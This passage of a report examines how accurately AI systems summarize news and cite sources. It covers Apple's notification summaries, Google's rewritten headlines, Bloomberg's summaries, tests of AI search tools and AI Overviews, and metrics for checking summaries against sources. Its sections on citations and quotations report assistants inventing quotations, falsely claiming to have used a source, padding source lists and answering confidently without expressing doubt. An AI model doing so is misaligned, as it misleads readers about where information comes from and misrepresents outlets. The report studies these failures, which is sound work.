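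GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in many ways besides reasoning, so its lead doesn't show that reasoning caused the improvement. Yuan and Zhang ran a fairer test by giving one model different amounts of reasoning. More reasoning did not reliably help and sometimes made the summaries less faithful. They suspect that more reasoning leads a model to elaborate when it should condense.

*HalluWorld* (2026), a test outside news, found much the same with newer models. It uses questions about a small artificial world whose facts the researchers control. GPT-5.5's error rate was 4.8% both with reasoning off and with it set to high. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at the maximum setting. Both models did far worse on questions about causes than on any other kind, and Claude's error rate on those questions rose from 19.7% to 27.1%.

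## AI-written headlines and news alerts

AI-written headlines and phone alerts reach people who didn't ask for them, and many of those people will read nothing else. They seldom cite evidence, though tapping one may open the original article. By contrast, someone who asks a browser to summarize an article already has it open and can check the summary against it. AI-written headlines and alerts also usually appear beside the outlet's name or icon, so readers will attribute any mistake to the outlet.

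Suppose the Westmouth Gazette sends three alerts in one morning, reporting that the council has voted to close the Dock Street pool, police have questioned a man about a fire at the library, and the mayor has agreed to meet angry swimmers. A phone might combine these as "Dock Street pool closes; man starts library fire; mayor angers swimmers," next to the Gazette's icon. The pool is still open, nobody has charged the man, and the swimmers were angry before the mayor agreed to meet them. A longer summary might clear up some of this in its next sentence, but an alert is too short for that.

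### Apple's notification summaries

Apple added notification summaries to the iPhone in iOS 18.1 as part of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. If three alerts from one app are waiting on the lock screen, the phone condenses them into one summary at the top of the stack, as iDownloadBlog's *How to turn off Apple Intelligence Notification Summary on iOS and Mac* explains. The phone can also shorten a single long notification.

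A language model on the phone writes the summaries. It has about three billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and is far smaller than the models behind the main chatbots. Its input is also short, because a journalist has already cut the story down to an alert. A commenter on MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) asked what the point was of summarizing something that was already a summary.

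On November 21, 2024, a summary under the New York Times' name included the words "Netanyahu arrested." The International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple faces criticism after shockingly bad Apple Intelligence headline errors*.

The error that drew the most attention came in December, when some BBC readers saw a summary that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself." Mangione, who was accused of fatally shooting the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, was alive in a Pennsylvania prison. 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione* quotes the full summary, which also mentioned a Syrian mother's hopes that Assad would be punished and a police raid on the South Korean president's office. The model probably kept the suspect's name and the shooting but got the victim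 wrong.

The BBC complained to Apple, which at first declined to comment, and the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders urged the company to disable the feature. More false alerts then appeared with the BBC's logo. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) mentions one that named Luke Littler the winner of a world darts final before it took place, and another that said the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. Journalists and social media users also reported faulty summaries of alerts from Sky News and the Washington Post.

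Apple responded to the BBC in January 2025 by promising an update that would make the role of AI clearer. It also noted that the summaries were optional, according to heise online's *Confusing AI summaries*. Critics thought this was not enough, because a clearer label would leave the false headline in place. In mid-January Apple suspended summaries for all news and entertainment apps, starting with test versions of iOS 18.3. Other apps kept their summaries, now in italics.

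Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines, a standard no language model can meet. In *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told the BBC that companies had no systematic way, apart from human oversight, to guarantee a model would never make things up. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*, called it irresponsible to let a model summarize headlines without human review.

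Human review is hard to arrange for text that a phone generates on the spot. Each phone summarizes whichever alerts are waiting, so the BBC could not see the false line before readers did or know how many had seen it. It could send those readers a correction, but their phones might also summarize the correction.

### The terms on which Apple's news summaries returned

Apple switched news summaries back on in July 2025, in a test version of iOS 26, and kept them in the finished release. The summaries now appear in italics with the notice "Summarized by Apple Intelligence," and users can report a bad one. The setup screen also carries a warning in red, quoted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information."

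Accounts differ on whether users have to turn the feature on. MacRumors and 9to5Mac describe a setup screen where users turn summaries on or off by category, with news and entertainment grouped together. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* reported that news summaries would turn on automatically for anyone who updated and enabled Apple Intelligence. If so, some users might have received summaries without ever reading the warning.

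The label helps the BBC because a reader who notices it knows that Apple's software wrote the line, though it doesn't make the line more accurate. Apple told users it had also improved the summaries, but heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reported that strange ones, ranging from funny to confusing, appeared again soon after the summaries returned.

Notification summaries were still available in iOS 26.2 in January 2026, when *How to Turn Off Summaries on iPhone* (Intriago, 2026) explained how to disable them. iOS 27 followed in September with what *Apple Intelligence has 20+ brand new features in iOS 27* (Christoffel, 2026) calls the next generation of Apple Intelligence. The errors of 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how often iPhone summaries misreport the news today.

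### Google's headlines in Discover

Google Discover is a personalized feed of stories. On Samsung Galaxy and Google Pixel phones, it opens when the user swipes right on the home screen. Search Engine Journal's *Google Tested AI Headlines In Discover. Now It’s Testing Them In Search* cites an analysis of more than 400 publishers in which Discover's share of their traffic from Google rose from 37% to about 68%.

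In December 2025, The Verge's *Google is experimentally replacing news headlines with AI clickbait nonsense* reported that Google was showing some users AI-written headlines of about four words in place of the outlets' own. The publication's name appeared next to each headline. A notice reading "Generated with AI, which can make mistakes" appeared only if the reader tapped "See more," and it didn't specify what was AI-generated. Other technology sites, including Android Authority, The Decoder and PC Gamer, soon repeated these examples or added their own. PC Gamer asked readers not to blame it for the AI-written headline on its story. The table includes two more examples, both from January.

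| What the article reported | Google's headline |
|---|---|
| PC Gamer: players of the video game Baldur's Gate 3 had found a way to build an army of unkillable children | "BG3 players exploit children" |
| Ars Technica: Valve's Steam Machine looks like a games console, but buyers shouldn't expect a console's price | "Steam Machine price revealed" |
| One AMD graphics card had outsold Nvidia's whole new range at a popular German retailer | "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" |
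| PCMag: the United States had not dropped its ban on foreign drones | "US reverses foreign drone ban" |
| The Verge: its awards for the best of the CES technology show | "Robots & AI Take CES" |

The Steam Machine headline would have broken Google's own rules if a publisher had written it. PC Gamer pointed out that Google can demote sites for promising a release date that the article doesn't reveal, and promising an unrevealed price is much the same.

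Google at first described the headlines as "a small UI experiment for a subset of Discover users." By late January 2026 it was calling them a feature that "performs well for user satisfaction," Hollister (2026) reported in *Google won’t stop replacing our news headlines with terrible AI*. By then the AI headlines were longer, and more of the stories in Hollister's feed kept their original headlines, but the AI headlines were still sometimes wrong. One announced the arrival of a handheld games device that had gone on sale in 2024. Another item credited a 3D screen to a company called Leia but linked to an article about a different company.

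Google denies that these are rewritten headlines. Its spokesperson told Hollister that each one is the title of an AI overview of a topic, that it "reflects information across a range of sites," and that it appears with links to related stories. Hollister objected that each item looks like a single outlet's story, with that outlet's picture and a link to its article.

Google's explanation may account for the drone headline. The Commerce Department had withdrawn a proposed restriction on drones because action by the Federal Communications Commission had made it redundant. PCMag warned that the headlines on some reports misleadingly suggested a reversal. A system that drew on many sites could have picked up the mistake from those reports and attached it to PCMag, one of the outlets that had corrected it. If so, the headline matched some of its sources but misrepresented PCMag's article, the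 only source readers could see. Jim Fisher, who wrote the article, said it made him "feel icky."

Some of the complaints are more about marketing than accuracy. Google changed the headline of a Verge story about sharper text on new screens to "New OLED Gaming Monitors Debut," which is dull but apparently not false. Publishers also write misleading headlines themselves. Hollister found that Google had left unchanged a Screen Rant headline about a free game download, although only one copy was being given away. The Verge competes for readers' clicks, and its parent company is suing Google over advertising, so its examples may not be typical. But anyone can check them by comparing the headlines with the linked articles.

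### Google's headlines in search results

In March 2026, The Verge found that Google was also rewriting its headlines in ordinary search results. One of its writers had tested an AI tool that promised to help people "cheat on everything," and the headline made clear that the tool hadn't worked. Google shortened the headline to "'Cheat on everything' AI tool," which The Verge complained almost sounded like an endorsement (quoted in Gruber, 2026). Another Verge headline, which teased Microsoft about the way it was renaming Copilot, became "Copilot Changes: Marketing Teams at it Again."

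Google has long changed the titles of pages in its results. Search Engine Journal cites an analysis of over 80,000 page titles that found Google had changed 61% of them, and a follow-up that put the figure at 76%. But the older system followed rules and took its wording from the page or from links to it, whereas the Copilot headline used a phrase that appears nowhere in the article. None of the new headlines carried a notice that Google had altered them, and Google's guidance for publishers describes no way to opt out.

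Google called this a "small" and "narrow" test meant to match titles better to what people search for. When heise online searched from Germany on March 22, it still got the original headlines for two of the affected articles (*Google rewrites headlines in search results with AI*, 2026). In April, Google told the Columbia Journalism Review that it had no plans to roll the feature out but would run similar experiments (*The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO*, 2026). Google was also testing Web Guide, a version of search in which every result has an AI-written description.

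Publishers had reason to be wary of that assurance, since the Discover headlines had gone from a small experiment to a feature in about a month. By January, Hollister was also getting some of these headlines as phone notifications, which opened a Gemini chatbot that tried to summarize the news.

Google seems to be planning more AI text for Discover. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Is Hiring To Generate AI Content For Discover* that Google's job listings in October 2026 described teams that would generate AI content for the feed. A month later, Southern (2026) reported in *Google Wants Discover To Cover Topics No One Has Written About* on an internal roadmap for a planned version of Discover that could tell users about events no outlet has covered. This would avoid putting a newspaper's name on Google's words, but readers who doubted such an item would have no article to check it against.

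### Summaries that publishers add themselves

Some news organizations put AI summaries on their own articles. Bloomberg, the financial news company, began adding three bullet points to the top of its stories, and the newspaper chain Gannett uses something similar.

Bloomberg had to correct at least three dozen AI summaries of its articles in the first three months of 2025. Price (2025) quotes a New York Times account of one case, in which Bloomberg correctly reported that President Trump would announce tariffs on cars as soon as that day, but the AI summary gave the wrong timing for a broader set of tariffs. Another summary wrongly reported that the United Steelworkers union opposed a mill owner's plans. The Washington Times (2025) found that Bloomberg had removed the summaries from at least 20 stories after publication, in one case because the summary hadn't attributed a claim about when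 tariffs would begin.

Bloomberg replied that 99% of its AI summaries meet its editorial standards, according to Slashdot's *Bloomberg's AI-Generated News Summaries Had At Least 36 Errors Since January* (2025). Both numbers could be right, since 36 failures would be 1% of 3,600 summaries, and a large news service can publish that many in three months. But the 36 errors are only those that somebody noticed and Bloomberg acted on, and Maier's research on newspaper corrections suggests that such a count can be far too low.

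Bloomberg could take down the summaries, which appeared under its name on its own site, directly above the article. The BBC had no such control over the Mangione alert.

### How often short summaries are wrong

Nobody seems to have published an error rate for AI-written news alerts or for Google's headlines. The evidence consists of screenshots from reporters and readers, who tend to share the worst ones. Google's "user satisfaction" doesn't measure accuracy, because people who never open the article can be satisfied with a false headline. A basic test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could save a month of alerts from several outlets, have phones summarize them in groups, and ask people to compare the summaries with the originals.

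The closest thing so far is AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), an audit of bias in Apple's on-device model. The nonprofit accessed the model through Apple's tools for app developers. It wrote 200 fictional news stories, each in four versions that differed only in the main character's ethnicity, and had the model summarize every version ten times. The summaries mentioned ethnicity 53% of the time for white characters, 64% for Black characters, 86% for Hispanic characters and 89% for Asian characters, according to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. Each mention agrees with the source, so an ordinary faithfulness check would not detect the pattern.

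The audit also used 200 real BBC headlines. The model kept women's first names in 80% of its summaries and men's in 69%, more often referring to men by surname alone.

Other tests did find invented claims. AI Forensics wrote 900 short scenarios that left it unclear which of two people a statement was about. In one, a clinic had two clients, one of whom was gay and one of whom had tested positive. Apple's model assigned the positive result to the gay client. It made unsupported links like this in 15% of the scenarios, and 72% of those links followed a stereotype. Google's Gemma3-1B, which is a third of the size, did so in only 6%, so small size can't fully explain the errors Apple's model made.

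The 15% isn't an error rate for news alerts. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, and the phone's feature may give the model different instructions than the researchers did. The audit also came out seven months before iOS 27.

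## Whether quotations and citations match their sources

Readers can check an AI answer by opening the pages it links to, and most assume quoted words are exact. In tests of AI assistants and Google's AI Overviews, many linked pages didn't support the answer, and some quotations were made up.

### How an answer gets its citations

In the most direct method, the model writes the citations along with the text. The system can number the pages it has retrieved, so that the model only has to put a number after each sentence, which software turns into a link. The link will work, but the model can choose the wrong number. If the model writes out the web address itself, it generates a likely string of characters, as it does with all text. The result can look just like one of the Westmouth Gazette's addresses but lead to an error page.

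Other systems write first and add links later. A separate program searches for a page that matches each finished sentence and attaches the link. These links work too, because the program picks from real pages, but the match may be based on little more than shared words. A sentence about the Dock Street pool opening in 1968 could get a link to the Gazette's report on the council vote, which mentions the pool but not the date.

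A third kind of tool records where a passage sits in the document and copies the words from there, so the model can't alter them. Many links in AI Overviews work somewhat like this, opening a page at a particular passage. Even an exact copy may not support the sentence beside it, or may mean something else in context, such as a joke from a humor column.

### Citation recall and citation precision

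*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test called ALCE with two measures that researchers still use. Citation recall is the share of an answer that its citations support, and citation precision is the share of those citations that help support it.

> Citation recall = statements that their citations fully support ÷ all statements
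>
> Citation precision = citations that count ÷ all citations

Let *s* be a statement and *C* the passages cited for it. Let φ(*C*, *s*) be 1 if the passages together entail the statement, meaning that if they are true it must be true, and 0 if they don't. In ALCE, a language model makes this judgment. A statement scores 1 for recall if it has at least one citation and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1, and 0 otherwise.

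A citation counts toward precision if its statement scored 1 for recall, unless the citation is irrelevant. It is irrelevant if the cited passage doesn't support the statement alone and the other cited passages together do.

Suppose an assistant gives this four-sentence answer about the pool, and the council's own notice says that the closure takes effect on June 30.

| Sentence | Pages cited | Fully supported? | Citations that count |
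|---|---|---|---|
| Westmouth council voted on Tuesday to close the Dock Street pool. | Gazette report; last year's story about a threat of closure | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| Seven members voted in favor and four against. | Gazette report | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The pool opened in 1968. | Gazette report | No | 0 of 1 |
| The closure will save $400,000 a year and takes effect on June 30. | Gazette report; council notice | Yes | 2 of 2 |

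Recall is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. Precision is 4 ÷ 6, or about 67%. The citation to last year's story doesn't count because the story doesn't report the vote and the first sentence is supported without it. Both citations in the last row count because removing either would leave part of the sentence unsupported, even though neither page supports the whole sentence.

If the assistant dropped the link after the 1968 sentence, precision would rise to 4 ÷ 5, or 80%, and recall would stay at 75%. A system can therefore improve its precision by citing less, which is one reason to report both numbers. The Gazette's mistake about the $400,000 would not affect either measure, since the answer agrees with the page.

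High citation scores don't guarantee a good answer either. Gao and colleagues point out that a system could get almost perfect scores by copying the first passage it retrieved and citing it. ALCE therefore also grades whether an answer is fluent and correct.

These measures can be used to compare ways of adding citations. On questions that Wikipedia can answer, an early version of ChatGPT that read five passages and cited them as it wrote had a citation recall of 73.6% and a precision of 72.5%. When it answered from memory and a program then matched each sentence with a passage, both scores fell to 26.7%, though the answers were nearly as correct.

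That comparison changes two things at once, because the second version of ChatGPT added its citations late and also hadn't read anything before it wrote. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of the timing. The researchers had Meta's Llama-3.1-70B write answers with citations, then removed the citations and had a much smaller model add its own. Precision rose from 58.1% to 65.9%, while recall fell from 61.4% to 54.8%. Answers from a second large model showed the same trade-off. So adding citations afterward can work about as well as adding them during writing, provided the model has read the pages before it writes.

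### Whether the model used the page it cites

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Germany, and it answers "Berlin" and cites a page from its search results that gives the same answer. The model would almost certainly have answered "Berlin" without the page, and the reply doesn't show whether the page made any difference.

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) distinguish correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited page supports the statement. It is faithful only if the model also retrieved that page and the page influenced the statement. Faithfulness here concerns how the model reached its answer, not whether a summary agrees with its source. If the model already has an answer and then finds a page to cite for it, they call the citation post-rationalized. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations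 were post-rationalized.

Citations that a separate program adds after the answer is finished fail this test by design, while those the model writes itself may or may not pass.

This may not matter to a reader who is only checking a fact, since the page does support it. It matters more to a newspaper that wants credit for its reporting, because the link may go to an outlet that contributed nothing to the answer. It is also a particular risk for news, because a model that answers from memory and then looks for a suitable page will do the same when its memory is out of date. In Wallat and colleagues' example, the model might cite a page about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears there. Copilot may have done something similar when it claimed that Francis was still pope and linked to a page that gave the date of his death.

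### The Tow Center's test of eight search tools

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave AI search tools an excerpt from a news article and asked where it came from, which is an easier task than supporting a claim. Columbia Journalism Review published the results in March 2025 as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, by Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar.

The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and chose an excerpt from each article. They gave every excerpt to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek, Copilot, Gemini, Grok 2 and Grok 3 and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. They then checked by hand whether each tool had found the right article, publisher and address.

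Together, the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37%, ChatGPT on 67% and Grok 3 on 94%. Gemini gave only one completely correct answer. DeepSeek credited excerpts to the wrong source 115 times out of 200.

The tools rarely expressed uncertainty. ChatGPT was wrong about 134 articles but expressed uncertainty in only 15 of its 200 answers, and it never declined to answer. The paid products, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, got more queries right than their free versions, but they also got more wrong because they were more likely to give a definite answer.

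Unlike the other tools, Copilot declined more often than it answered. TechSpot reports figures that fit only Copilot, with 66 of 96 answers completely wrong. That is a third of the 200 queries but more than two-thirds of the answers. Declining spared users many errors but did not make the remaining answers more reliable.

More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken links. Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages, sometimes even when it had identified the right article. Grok 2 tended to link to a publisher's homepage, leaving the reader to search for the story.

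Some links went to copies of articles on other sites. Perplexity Pro had a partnership with the Texas Tribune, but for three of the ten Tribune excerpts it cited syndicated copies, which other sites publish with permission. The free version of Perplexity cited an unofficial copy once. ChatGPT, whose crawler USA Today blocks, cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article. The original publisher loses the credit and the visit when an answer cites a copy, but citation recall and precision would show no problem if the copy supports every word of the answer.

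Deals with AI companies didn't ensure accurate citations. Time, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers the tools identified most accurately, though none of those companies' tools got all ten of its excerpts right. The San Francisco Chronicle's owner, Hearst, had an agreement with OpenAI that covered the paper, and the Chronicle allowed OpenAI's search crawler, but ChatGPT identified only one of the paper's ten articles and gave no link to it. Ten excerpts per publisher are too few to show whether a deal helps a little.

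Blocking a crawler didn't reliably prevent a chatbot from identifying a publisher's articles. Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from articles it should not have been able to read. Columbia Journalism Review acknowledges that Perplexity Pro might have found the information through other pages that discussed or quoted the articles.

The researchers chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search showed the original among its first three results. The task was therefore possible, but the test doesn't fairly compare AI tools with ordinary search, because Google was certain to succeed. Few people use a chatbot to trace an excerpt, and the researchers ran each query only once. Nobody seems to have repeated the test since, and the companies have replaced the models that were tested. The percentages are best read as a record of how these products handled links in February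 2025.

### Invented and altered quotations

The EBU's raters, working a few months later, checked quotations as well as links. They found significant problems with quotations in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation. Gemini had the highest rate, at 20% of its 290 answers with quotations. Copilot quoted least and had the lowest rate, at 4%. The combined rate for ChatGPT and Perplexity works out at about 10%.

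The BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham, England, had gone on strike. The answer contained three faulty quotations. Perplexity attributed one to the Unite union and another to a city council spokesperson, but the BBC could not find either in the cited articles or anywhere else. The third, under the heading "Key Quotes," had Unite's leader, Sharon Graham, complaining of "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation." In the cited BBC article, she complained of "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation."

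The quotation marks in that last line attribute to Graham words that Graham didn't use. Without them, the line would be a tolerable paraphrase, though "compensation" is narrower than "mitigation." A model generates a quotation the same way it generates the text around it, and adding quotation marks doesn't make it copy from the source.

A small change to a quotation can greatly alter its meaning. In an answer to the German broadcaster ZDF, Perplexity misquoted the end of a European Parliament statement about Türkiye, writing that EU membership criteria "remain unmet" when the original wording was that they "are not up for negotiation." Perplexity also left out who made the statement.

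Some misquotations seem to be altered versions of real quotations. ChatGPT told Radio-Canada, Canada's French-language public broadcaster, that Justin Trudeau had described US tariffs as a "stupid trade war." Trudeau had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do," and several outlets reported that he had denounced a "stupid" trade war. The evaluator thought ChatGPT had probably extended the quotation marks from one word to three.

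An assistant can also attribute an accurate quotation to the wrong person. ChatGPT told LRT that Volodymyr Zelensky had called Ukraine's minerals deal with the United States "balanced and fair." The speaker was Yulia Svyrydenko, then the economy minister, and the page ChatGPT cited attributed the quotation to her. A tool that copies exact passages would have prevented the errors in the Birmingham answer but not this one, unless it also copied the speaker's name.

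### Links that don't support the answer

Gemini did poorly on sourcing in the EBU study because 42% of its answers gave no link to a specific page and 54% made false or unverifiable claims to have used a source. No other assistant made such claims in more than 4% of its answers.

When CBC, Canada's English-language public broadcaster, asked Gemini about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini wrote that CBC News "emphasizes" the role of climate change and listed factors "according to CBC News." None of its five links went to CBC. They went to NPR, PBS, an encyclopedia and two other sites. One of these pages may well have supported the claim about climate change. ALCE's measures would then give the sentence a full score if the check left out the attribution to CBC.

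The request to use CBC's sources may have prompted these false credits. How often links were missing varied by broadcaster. In the BBC's results, only one answer across all assistants lacked a direct link, down from 25 in the first round.

The other assistants more often gave links that didn't support their answers. ChatGPT answered a question from the Swiss broadcaster SRF about China's exports with detailed figures, many of which appeared in neither of its two sources. Yle called such links "ceremonial citations" because they make an answer look well researched.

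Perplexity sometimes padded its list of sources. When VRT asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT links but referred to only three in the text. The others included articles about first-class train seats and a 2012 mumps outbreak. ALCE's precision measure would miss most of this padding because it counts only citations attached to a statement.

The Norwegian broadcaster NRK also received invented web addresses from Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT, some of them pointing to its own site. NRK worried that readers who followed a dead link on a polarizing topic might think it had quietly deleted a story.

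### Two studies of Google's AI Overviews

In 2026, two groups measured how well the links in AI Overviews support the text. Xu and colleagues found that 11% of claims lacked support. Oumi, an AI startup working for the New York Times, found that 56% of correct answers were not fully supported. These figures are closer than they look because the first counts individual claims and the second counts whole answers, which can contain several claims.

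Xu and colleagues had a language model check 98,020 claims from 7,491 Overviews. For 7.0% of the claims, no cited page mentioned the point. For example, one Overview said Coachella tickets were available on the website AXS, but none of its sources mentioned this. Another 2.7% contradicted a cited page. One Overview said the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, but according to its source, the mission would only loop around it. For another 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

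Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews with 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers that OpenAI created to test models. It ran them as Google searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the model behind Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The New York Times published the results in April, in an article that also ran as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*. The share of answers that were correct rose from 85% to 91%. Of the correct answers, the share that their links did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

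An AI Overview counts as "correct" here if it answers the question asked, even if other details are wrong. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions one that gave the baseball pitcher Dick Drago's correct age at death but the wrong date of death. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that with Gemini 3, only 39% of Overviews were both correct and fully supported.

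The 11% is a share of claims, while the 56% is a share of answers, and an answer fails if even one of its claims lacks support. If each claim has an 11% chance of being unsupported, and the claims are independent, the chance that an answer with six claims contains at least one unsupported claim is:

> 1 − 0.89⁶ ≈ 1 − 0.50 = 50%

The Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected had about 13 claims each. By the same calculation, only 22% of answers that long would be fully supported. The actual share was 41.9%, so unsupported claims must tend to cluster in the same answers. Overviews about the weather, for instance, often had many unsupported claims because the cited forecasts had changed by the time the researchers saved them.

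| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi, with Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Trending US searches | Factual questions from SimpleQA |
| Text compared with each claim | Full text of the cited pages, except social media | Only the passages the links pointed to, with page titles and addresses |
| Unsupported claims | 11% | 33% |
| Answers with at least one unsupported claim | 58% | 56% of the correct answers |

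The two studies' rates are nearly the same when counted by answer, but Oumi's is three times as high when counted by claim, so the agreement is partly coincidental. The Overviews Oumi examined may have contained fewer claims, or their unsupported claims may have been concentrated in fewer Overviews.

The checkers could read different amounts of each page, which probably explains some of the gap. If a link pointed to the second paragraph of a page and the fact was in the fifth, Xu and colleagues would count the claim as supported and Oumi would not. Oumi's stricter rule reflects what a reader sees after following the link, but a claim that fails it may still be supported elsewhere on the page. Oumi acknowledges that Google's model may also have read text outside the linked passages.

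The figure from Xu and colleagues may be too high. They did not collect posts from social media sites such as Facebook and YouTube, which Overviews often cite. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the rate of unsupported claims would fall from 11% to about 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, so the true rate for their sample is probably between the two.

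Oddly, Overviews became more accurate while their links got worse. Webb notes that models that reason before answering have seemed to hallucinate more in other tests. Gemini 3 may instead have learned more facts in training and be adding true details that its sources don't contain, like the 1968 opening date in the Westmouth answer. Oumi's results can't distinguish between these explanations.

When an answer is wrong, poor links make the mistake harder to catch. Asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, an Overview gave 1987 instead of 1986. It linked to a Facebook post that didn't give the date, a travel blog that was vague about it and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. An answer can also be wrong when the linked page is correct. Another Overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but it linked to the organization's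 list of members, which included him.

### Google's objections

Google told the New York Times that the Oumi study had "serious holes." It objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't resemble what people search for. In *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, Ortiz (2026) quotes a fuller statement in which Google also criticizes using one AI to grade another.

The objection about the questions is partly fair. OpenAI selected questions that at least one of its own models had answered incorrectly, and The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* adds that OpenAI designed the test for models without internet access. Questions chosen to be hard will produce more errors than ordinary searches, although looking up the answers online should make them easier. Maarten Sap, who studies language models at Carnegie Mellon University,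 told Ortiz that Google's point was "somewhat valid" but that outside testing was still essential.

Mistakes in SimpleQA's answers probably matter less. Google prefers a corrected version with about a quarter as many questions, but Oumi says Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. A wrong answer in the test also affects only whether Oumi counts an Overview as correct, not whether a link supports a sentence.

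A more serious weakness of the 56% figure is that Oumi's own AI program, HallOumi++, judged whether the links supported the text. Oumi checked 25 accurate Overviews by hand and found few mistakes, but that sample is small for such a large claim. Oumi also sells a platform for building models like HallOumi++ and advertises it in its post about the study.

Xu and colleagues also used an AI grader but tested it more thoroughly. Two people reviewed 100 of its judgments and agreed with 98. In the other two, the grader was too lenient. Google's complaint about unrealistic questions doesn't apply to this study, because it used searches that many people were making at the time.

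The New York Times' most alarming figure, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, is also its least certain. It is based on more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. A 9% error rate would mean about 51 million wrong answers an hour if every search produced an Overview. Xu and colleagues found that only 13.7% of trending searches did, and applying that share to all searches reduces the total to about seven million. Both totals also assume that Google gets ordinary searches wrong as often as SimpleQA questions, which neither study measured.

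## Checking summaries against sources by machine

Programs measured many of the error rates in the last few sections. Xu and colleagues had 98,020 claims to check in Google's AI Overviews, and a person spending two minutes on each would have needed about 3,300 hours. But checking programs also make mistakes, which can more than double a reported error rate.

### Why counting shared words fails

For years, researchers graded AI summaries mainly with ROUGE, a family of scores based on word overlap. ROUGE needs a human-written reference summary of the same article. The simplest version works like this:

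> ROUGE-1 recall = words of the reference that also appear in the summary ÷ all words in the reference

Suppose the reference for the Westmouth Gazette's report is "Westmouth council voted to close the Dock Street pool."

| Summary | Words shared with the reference | Score | Agrees with the report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westmouth council voted to keep the Dock Street pool. | 8 of 9 | 89% | No |
| The town's swimming pool will shut, councillors have decided. | 2 of 9 | 22% | Yes |

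The false summary gets one word wrong, and ROUGE weights that word the same as "the." Counting pairs of words doesn't help, because the false summary shares six of the reference's eight pairs and the true one shares none. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) notes that older measures of this kind rely too much on surface similarity and agree poorly with human judgments.

ROUGE also can't score an assistant's summary of this morning's news, because nobody has written a reference summary to compare it with. The methods below compare the summary with the news report itself.

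### Entailment, one sentence at a time

An entailment model estimates the probability that one text, if true, makes another true. Early attempts to use these models to check summaries against their sources failed. In one test, ordinary entailment models correctly judged whether a summary was faithful only 52% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, traced the problem to length. The models had learned from pairs of single sentences, and researchers were giving them whole articles. SummaC instead takes a report and a summary, splits both into sentences and scores every possible pair. For each summary sentence it keeps the score of the report sentence that supports it best, and then it averages those scores. If the summary has *N* sentences and *E*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that report sentence *i* entails summary sentence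 *j*, then:

> SummaC score = (1/*N*) × the sum, over all summary sentences *j*, of the highest *E*(*i*, *j*)

In Laban and colleagues' example, the sentences of a three-sentence summary have best scores of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average 0.67. The 0.04 belongs to the unsupported sentence. When the same model received the whole article and the whole summary at once, it missed the error and gave a probability of 0.91 that the article supported the summary.

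Now take this summary of the Gazette's report:

> Westmouth council voted seven to four to close the Dock Street pool. The closure will save $400,000 a year. The pool opened in 1968.

An entailment model might produce the following scores, which are invented for illustration.

| Sentence in the report | Vote of seven to four to close | Saving of $400,000 | Opening in 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council voted on Tuesday to close the pool. | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
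| Seven members voted in favor and four against. | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The closure will save the town $400,000 a year. | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Best score | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The average is 0.45. The method correctly marks down the opening date, which isn't in the report, but it scores the first sentence too low. That sentence combines facts from two sentences of the report, so neither one entails it alone. Comparing blocks of two sentences would fix this example, and in Laban and colleagues' tests it worked about as well overall as comparing single sentences.

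### Questions and single claims

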